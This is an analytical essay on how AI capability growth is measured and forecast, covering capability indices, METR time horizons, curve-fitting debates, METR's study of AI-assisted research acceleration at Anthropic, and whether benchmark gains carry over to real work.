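Part of the difficulty is that one score covers several skills. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall under the older scoring method, 170 for maths and 164 for software, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a score of 164 would convert to a time horizon of about 25 hours, while Claude Fable 5.1's software score of 167 would convert to 38. The conversion is good enough to compare trends, but not to predict a particular model's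 horizon.

### What a scale has to provide

Both charts may describe the same models, but the kind of scale each uses determines which one shows how fast capability itself is growing.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Race placings, for example, don't show whether the winner was a second or an hour ahead. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as hours or dollars, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that something doubled.

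A claim of linear growth needs at least an interval scale, and a claim of exponential growth needs a ratio scale. On an ordinal scale neither term means anything, because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, and such a relabelling can turn a straight line into an exponential.

Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

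### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody yet has an interval scale for AI capability. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who says that capability is growing linearly or exponentially needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of capability.
2. Every available number measures something else, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the time a human would need for a task.
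3. More capable models tend to get higher numbers, but nobody knows more than that about how the numbers relate to capability.
4. A relation of that kind preserves the order of the models and can stretch or shrink the gaps between them by any amount.

The data can therefore show that one model is more capable than another, but not by how much, so they cannot show the shape of the growth.

The gaps in the ECI depend on the assumption that, as capability rises, scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Under that assumption, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and give different gaps. Lewis does not think this matters much to the overall picture, because replacing each score with the model's rank gives a very similar chart.

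Lewis worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the maths, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at, so the steeper line since 2024 might come partly from the tests. METR's suite could have a similar problem, because it joins a set of very short coding tasks to a set of longer ones, and progress seems to speed up about where models move from one to the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it means that the ECI and METR's horizons confirm each other less strongly than they appear to.

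Time horizons are measured in hours, a real unit, so they look like an exception. Lewis replies that the number of hours a task takes depends on the people doing it. The time someone needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability, so a model that improves by equal steps would pass tasks of exponentially increasing length. He adds that if hours measured capability directly, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5.

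This last example is the weakest part of the case because it relies on a feeling about how big the upgrade was. Lewis accepts that such feelings might be compressed, as people's sense of loudness is, but that doesn't provide a unit for measuring the upgrade either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that combining more benchmarks probably wouldn't help, because the distortions in a large collection of tests are unlikely to cancel out.

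One finding about growth still holds under these premises. If progress suddenly gets faster on one scale, it also changes abruptly on any other scale smoothly related to it, so the 2024 break does not depend on choosing points over hours. The break could still be an artifact of the tests changing at the same moment, which is Lewis's separate worry.

### Which forecasts survive a change of scale

The argument applies to capability in general. Many forecasts concern something narrower that people can count.

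| Forecast | Unit | Effect of changing the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| The next record model will be better than the current one | None needed | None, because only the order matters |
| AI will be twice as capable in two years | None exists | The claim has no fixed meaning |
| Progress will be slower next year than this year | None exists | The answer can reverse |
| A model will do 40-hour tasks half the time by a given date | Hours | None |
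| A correct GPQA answer will cost a tenth as much in a year | Dollars | None |
| AI will do half the tasks in an occupation | Share of tasks | None, but growth must stop by 100% |

People most often misunderstand each other about the third row. Suppose the best model gains 14 ECI points one year and 12 the next. Progress on the index has slowed, but under the five-point rule, a model that began with a 27-hour horizon would have gained about 160 hours in the first year and about 800 in the second.

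Hours are also ambiguous, because they depend on whose time is counted. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. A tenfold correction does not change the doubling time, but it delays every milestone by about 14 months at one doubling every 4.3 months.

The choice of scale still matters when extending a trend, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another, but past data can test that choice. Epoch AI's line would reach 180 ECI points in September 2027, and doubling the horizon every 4.3 months reaches the matching number of hours on the same date. Linear growth in ECI points and exponential growth in hours are therefore two descriptions of the same forecast. Adding a constant number of hours each month gives a far later date, and that method had already fallen 15-fold short of METR's measurements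 between February 2025 and November 2026.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends following specific milestones, usage, investment and what people will pay, although this data is slower to arrive and harder to collect. Lewis likewise thinks economic measures are the least bad. These measures don't all follow the same curve either. AI companies' revenue and capital spending have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to see.

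The linear view may be the natural one for the share of work that AI can do. If tasks are spread evenly across lengths on a logarithmic axis, with as many between one and two hours as between ten and twenty, every doubling of the time horizon adds the same share of them. Lewis found roughly this pattern in METR's suite, where each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points more tasks passed. At 2.8 doublings a year, the time horizon grows sevenfold each year while the share of tasks passed rises by about 17 points.

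## Whether the curve will flatten or steepen

Anyone who extends a trend, whether in index points or in hours, assumes its rate will hold. Growth could flatten, as every exponential eventually does. It could also speed up, for example because AI systems help build their successors.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that flattening might already have begun. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the monthly gain in hours begins to fall, was 6 June 2025. On this fit, the time horizon was by then halfway to its ceiling.

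They also proposed a cause. In their account, bigger models and more training data drove progress until further scaling became too expensive, and then reasoning took over. They write the horizon h of a model released on date d as

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models that don't reason), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The two multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model to work on and makes that model much more useful. When both b and r are sigmoids, base capability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning passes its own on 6 June 2026. This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

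Several S-curves can together look like one exponential, according to a theorem in the paper. Suppose that progress is the product of three technologies that reach their inflection points one after another. Before the first inflection point, all three grow exponentially and their growth rates add up to, say, 3 units. As each technology matures, the total growth rate falls by one unit, to 2, then 1, then 0. Progress can therefore look exponential for a long time and still stop unless someone invents a new technology.

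In the theorem, the growth rate can only fall, but METR's horizons started doubling faster around 2024. The fitted model can fit this speed-up because its reasoning term is zero until the first reasoning model appears. But if a new technology can speed growth up as well as sustain it, a forecast of flattening depends on no comparable technology arriving. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

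### Why the closer fit gave a worse forecast

Ge and colleagues compared curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's measurements. The square root of that average gives a typical error, apparently in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
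| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both splines (flexible joined curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid fits best by a wide margin, but the comparison favours it because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes also give the newest models nearly all the weight. Missing GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes by a factor of two adds 16 to the sum, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds 188. So the sigmoid, with three adjustable parameters, mostly describes the eight models released since September 2024. Over such a short period, a straight line, a noisy exponential and the middle of an S-curve look much alike.

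Unlike Epoch AI, Ge and colleagues did not test their curves on models left out of the fit. They list this as a limitation and say they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves.

The paper's sigmoid still implies a forecast. At its June 2025 midpoint, the record lay between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 137. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, so this one would level off between about three and four and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 above that range, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but the model is not among the 15 in the paper. The error range for that measurement started below two hours, so it could not refute the sigmoid alone.

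Within two weeks of the preprint, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an upper limit of 98 hours according to the newsletter Natural 20. METR later lowered the estimate to about 12 hours and the upper limit to 66. Part of the gap comes from METR's enlarged task suite, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours. Doubling that gives a generous ceiling of about 7 hours, still well below 12 but above the lower limit of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6.

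The version with two technologies held up longer because it predicted that growth would continue until mid-2026. METR's old trend implies a horizon of five or six hours by July. By then, reasoning capability would have passed its midpoint, so it could at most double again, which would limit the horizon to roughly 10 to 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours in November. They used new tasks, but those tasks would have had to inflate the horizon more than twofold for the forecast to hold.

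The evidence for flattening was somewhat stronger at a stricter success rate. The Decoder noted that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. In February, METR put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 hour 3 minutes, so that plateau was also short. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 is nonetheless titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is firmer than the preprint's title.

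### Forecasters who expected the bend too early

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander used the paper as the main example in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but objects that nobody can tell from this when it will happen. The record for aircraft speed, for instance, rose through three or four generations of engine. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody wanted to pay for a successor.

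Solar power is Alexander's best-known example of the opposite mistake. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would soon level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander also cites United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing while the rates kept dropping.

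These cases show that experts can expect a bend too early many times in a row, but not how often that happens, because Alexander chose cases where the forecasts failed. A list of trends that bent when expected would also be easy to compile, and could include most epidemics. The examples are better evidence against assuming that a trend will bend soon because it has already gone surprisingly far.

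### The rule that a trend lasts about as long as it has

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as the default for a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, someone who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, though one would be quite likely if the last eruption was ten minutes ago.

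To derive the rule, suppose that a trend lasts T years in total, that it is now t years old, and that today is a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if that fraction is at most t/(t + s), so

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The median forecast is that it lasts another seven years, equal to its current age.

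Alexander says the trend would continue for seven years "on average", but under this formula the mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. The formula belongs to the Pareto family of distributions, in which the chance of at least s more years is (t/(t + s))ᵃ. Alexander's figure corresponds to a = 1. For the mean remaining life to equal the trend's age, a must be 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is then 40%.

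The starting date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a change within two years, a = 1 | Same, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 20 months | 55% | 79% |

Alexander's wording supports the last row, because the rule counts from the last time the trend changed, and Epoch AI found that three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The rule gives the chance of a change in either direction, so even the 55% includes the chance of another acceleration as well as of flattening.

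The assumption that people are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began watching METR's chart closely because its values had become large enough to matter, and nobody knows whether such moments tend to come early or late in a trend. More importantly, the rule is meant for people who know nothing about the causes. Alexander says that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level should either accept the default or model the causes, including the growth of data centres and the pace of algorithmic progress. Ge and colleagues did name a cause, but their model includes only the release date of each AI system and whether it reasons, not computing power or money.

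### Computing power, reinforcement learning and spending

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000%. As yearly multiples, these are about 2.4, 3 and 21. Cheaper and better chips would then account for the factor of about 1.25 between spending and capacity, and other gains, mainly better algorithms, for the factor of about 7 between capacity and output.

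Spending probably can't keep growing like this. *Proof Pending*, from the investment firm AllianceBernstein, shows annual growth in capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle peaking near 90% in 2024 and falling to about 10% by 2030. If spending on AI computing slowed as much and the other two factors stayed the same, quality-adjusted output would still grow almost tenfold a year. In practice, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A slowdown in spending therefore points to slower growth within a few years, not a plateau.

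Reinforcement learning might reach a limit sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about METR's enlarged suite, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that spends 5% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending up to 20-fold without a bigger budget. One that already spends half can only double it, and after that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

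The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The post put growth at ten times a year, and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months works out to the same rate. The prediction still has a year left. If it proves wrong, the companies would have to be further from the limit than the post assumed, or have found other sources of progress.

Imas and Garicano argue that recent progress has been fast because companies are simply using more inputs. If they are right, progress will stay fast only while inputs keep growing at the higher rate. Todd suggests a one-off version of this explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, so Anthropic may have made one unusually large increase in training compute and brought forward gains that it could not repeat. Todd also thinks the jump might have been a fluke, or that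 Anthropic, which had lagged on the ECI, might just have been catching up.

Acceleration that comes from AI's own contribution to research could behave differently, because better models would then speed up work on the next ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of this is happening without data that AI companies normally keep secret.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR obtained such data from one company, Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models,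 records of training compute and headcount, staff surveys, code output and internal forecasts. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year from October 2025 as it had previously made in two years. The result depends on which models and methods METR includes.

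| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Earlier figure from Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

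Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the system card's 1.7 because METR added newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

The estimate for all developers is the most important check, because it suggests that part of the gain is specific to Anthropic. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Only the first explanation would mean 1.9 is too high. In either case, the evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled.

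METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, and roughly guesses the share at 80%. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI assistance adds about 0.7, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the share very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

METR is, however, confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This narrows the explanation Imas and Garicano favour without ruling it out, because inputs also include staff, data and the computing power used for experiments. METR had expected that a large acceleration would require some other input to grow a great deal, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. It considers AI labour the most likely candidate.

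### How much AI assistance speeds up research

Several other measures of AI's contribution are much higher, but METR gives them little weight. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, researchers who write experiments in a tenth of the time may still wait just as long for them to run.

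The amount of code merged is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, suppose that research output is the product of coding and all other work, each raised to the power of its share of a researcher's time. Eight times the code then multiplies output by 8ᶠ, where f is the share of time spent on coding, so output doubles if that share is a third.

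The weak point is the value of a line of code, since AI models can easily write longer code than necessary. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Researchers outside Anthropic had expected less. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as fast at everything they do. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR therefore had no obvious prior commitment to the result, which makes it somewhat more credible.

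### Redaction and other doubts

The main criticism of the study is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

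Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress could help the company with investors and support Amodei's call.

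*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

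The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also says its estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or because more automation could speed up progress further. METR adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

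The possibility of a slow baseline deserves the most attention because public data also support it. METR's doubling time for public models, 3.6 months, is almost the same as its January estimate for models since 2024. If progress had become twice as fast across the whole industry, the change should have been visible by now, unless companies are not releasing the models that show their fastest progress. METR's data on internal models suggest that Anthropic, at least, is holding such models back.

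### Whether the speed-up can continue

Growth at a steady 1.9 times the old rate would still be a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but a steeper one. For the line to keep bending upwards, each generation of models must add more to research than the last. METR saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and concludes that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

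*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. According to what METR heard at Anthropic, AI has so far contributed mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

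Judgement is one likely bottleneck. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work is hard to check and therefore hard to train with reinforcement learning, as is choosing a research direction. If people must keep making these judgements, their speed will limit how much AI can accelerate research.

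The table starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and gives the 50% horizon eighteen months later under four assumptions.

| Growth from November 2026 | 50% time horizon in May 2028 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid that is at its midpoint now | Under 54 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, the rate for 2019 to 2025 | About 160 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, the present rate | About 860 hours |
| 1.4 times the present rate | About 3,500 hours |

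A sigmoid at its midpoint has less than one doubling left, so the first row is a hard limit. The last row applies METR's speed-up factor of 1.4 to all developers, though the present rate may already include some of that speed-up. Even a return to the slow growth of the early 2020s would multiply the horizon by six, so models would stay close to their present level only if the ceiling were already near.

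## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

All these forecasts measure progress in hours of work, mostly on programming tasks that a computer can score. Many critics accept that models are improving exponentially at such tasks but doubt that these hours match hours of ordinary work, where instructions are vague and often nobody has defined success in advance.

Models could be less capable at ordinary work but improve just as fast, which would only delay the forecasts. Or they could also improve more slowly, and the gap would keep growing. If the time horizon on real work is shorter than the benchmark one by a factor G, and both double every T months, real work reaches today's benchmark level after

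delay = T · log₂ G

A hundredfold gap between the time horizons on benchmarks and on real work is less than seven doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, real work lags benchmarks by about two years. If the horizon on real work doubled only every seven months, the gap would double about every seven and a half months, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

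### Task lengths inside Google and OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that models fall short in both ways. He used data that AI companies had only just begun to publish. In September, OpenAI released monthly figures on how often its agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks, grouped by task length. Google followed with a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its figures in November.

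Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. In his comparison, the 80% horizons that the five-point rule predicts from the models' ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six hours and nine hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

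Naam raised the figure from OpenAI's data to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says this uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. The benchmark figure is also uncertain, because it is converted from ECI scores. For GPT-6 Astra, the same conversion gave almost twice the longest horizon that METR measured for any public model in November, so the true gap may be smaller than 33-fold.

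His more important claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does conclude that AI has automated some components of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

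### How OpenAI measured the tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to classify and assess the work that researchers gave to coding agents. Task length was the estimated time a human would need, whereas most of METR's original task lengths came from timing people. OpenAI did not specify whether the human in its estimates already knew the project.

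It also counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This probably favours the agents, since critics expect them to do badly on work with an unclear outcome. Researchers also helped with many of the successes in the September data. Over the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The first two rows of the table give the success rates OpenAI published in November for work that agents completed on their own. The last two rows are calculated from those rates using METR's logistic curve, assuming that all tasks in a group have the same length, in the middle of the group's range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

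| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The two grew at different rates because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, with its slope, β, falling from 1.0 to about 0.66. Agents got much better at long tasks but, on this estimate, still failed nearly as many short ones.

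The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve far below two hours from only two points. They are close to Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure upward. Still, failures unrelated to task length would produce this pattern. If one request in ten is ambiguous or runs into a broken tool, no model can succeed on more than 90% of tasks, however short they are. As models improve and approach 90%, their 80% horizon becomes very sensitive to that limit.

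Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the trend. OpenAI warned that they may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. With three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, it would be 66%, even with the same model. But OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work, which would hold success rates down as models improved.

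The next table starts from Naam's 16 minutes and 33-fold gap. It assumes that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time of the 80% horizon on real work | Horizon after 18 months | Time to reach today's benchmark level | Gap after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as on METR's benchmark | 8.5 hours | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months, as for OpenAI's 50% horizon | 3.2 hours | 25 months | 87-fold |
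| 19 months, as for OpenAI's 80% horizon | 31 minutes | 8 years | About 550-fold |

The growth rate matters much more than the 33-fold gap, though the gap sounds like the stronger half of Naam's argument. Seven months of data from one company is too little to choose between the last two rows.

### Why experts need less time on familiar work

The two measures differ in level partly because they count different people's time. Suppose a program has a bug with a one-line fix. An engineer who wrote the program might fix it in 12 minutes. A contractor would have to install the software, read the code and work out what it should do, and might need two hours. METR would record a two-hour task, while someone estimating the engineer's time would record 12 minutes. If an agent succeeds on half of such tasks, its horizon is two hours on METR's measure and 12 minutes on the other.

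METR accepts that its times are probably too long for this reason, and its own engineers were ten times as fast as its contractors, which shows how large the effect can be. Naam replies that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. But if a factor of ten does apply, the remaining gaps are only about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google, or six to seven months of progress at METR's rate. At the 50% level, a tenfold correction would account for nearly all of the gap, because METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data, although the models and tasks differ.

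OpenAI does not say whether its estimates assume a newcomer. If they do, the two measures already count roughly the same thing, so the correction does not apply and the full gap remains.

Real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of the code. METR's tasks leave these out so that people and models start with the same background, but an agent working for an experienced engineer starts with much less than the engineer has.

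### Objections to METR's tasks and timings

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is so flawed that it is hard to say what it shows. He first objects that its tasks are unrealistic. METR notes in its original paper that, unlike real tasks, its tasks rarely involve other people or agents, seldom penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that change only when the agent changes them. METR scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

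That finding concerns how well models perform at a given time. Todd points out that METR found a similar rate of improvement on the messier tasks, which suggests that models will be able to do them too, but later. This is the best evidence in METR's data that gains on more realistic tasks are only delayed. However, it covers models only up to early 2025, and even the messiest tasks were far tidier than original research.

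METR's later work supports the same reading for other subjects, where it also found exponential trends but from very different starting points. Horizons for maths were close to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, or five to seven doublings, partly because models perceive images poorly. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test made of paid freelance programming jobs, is an exception. A job's price should roughly track how long it takes, but models were no more likely to succeed on cheap jobs than on expensive ones. Thomas Kwa of METR says he still doesn't know why. A time horizon has little meaning for any kind of work where length doesn't predict difficulty.

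Witkin also thinks models may have seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite, have solutions on the public internet. Memorised answers would raise every recent model's score, so they probably distort the level of the scores more than the trend, unless newer models have memorised more. Kwa describes a related problem that is harder to fix. Companies train models by reinforcement learning on whatever a computer can grade, so a computer-graded benchmark would overstate real ability unless it were more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

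Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. METR had only 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, about three each, and found most of the people through its staff's professional contacts. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it offered bonuses for success and speed. According to Witkin, people who succeeded got half their hourly rate for each hour the task took on average, and the fastest person got another full hourly rate for each of those hours. On a four-hour task at $100 an hour, taking an extra hour earns $100, while finishing first earns $400. Someone with a one-in-three chance of finishing first would lose about $133 on average by giving it up, but people who knew they were slow had less reason to hurry.

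Kwa replies that even large errors of this kind would change the trend only slightly, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR overestimated its longest tasks threefold relative to its shortest, that would add about one and a half doublings, or 12%, to the growth since 2019. The reply is weaker for recent growth, because going from one hour to 27 hours takes fewer than five doublings, and the same error would account for a third of them. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised the same concern about METR's estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

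### The 50% success rate

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. His main objection is that METR's chart requires only 50% success. He thinks the central problem with generative AI is reliability, which the chart does not address.

How much this matters depends on the cost of checking. If a person needs t hours to do a task, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours, then trying the agent first saves time on average when

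c < p · t

At a 50% success rate, an agent is worth trying on a two-hour task if someone can check the result in under an hour. Programmers often can by running the code. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. When nobody can check the result quickly, or a mistake does damage before anyone finds it, the agent has to be right nearly every time.

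METR's curve gives an idea of how far off that is. With a slope of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a four-hour horizon at 80%, about 50 minutes at 95% and ten minutes at 99%. The 80% figure agrees with METR's for Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% and 99% figures are guesses, since Kwa says measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

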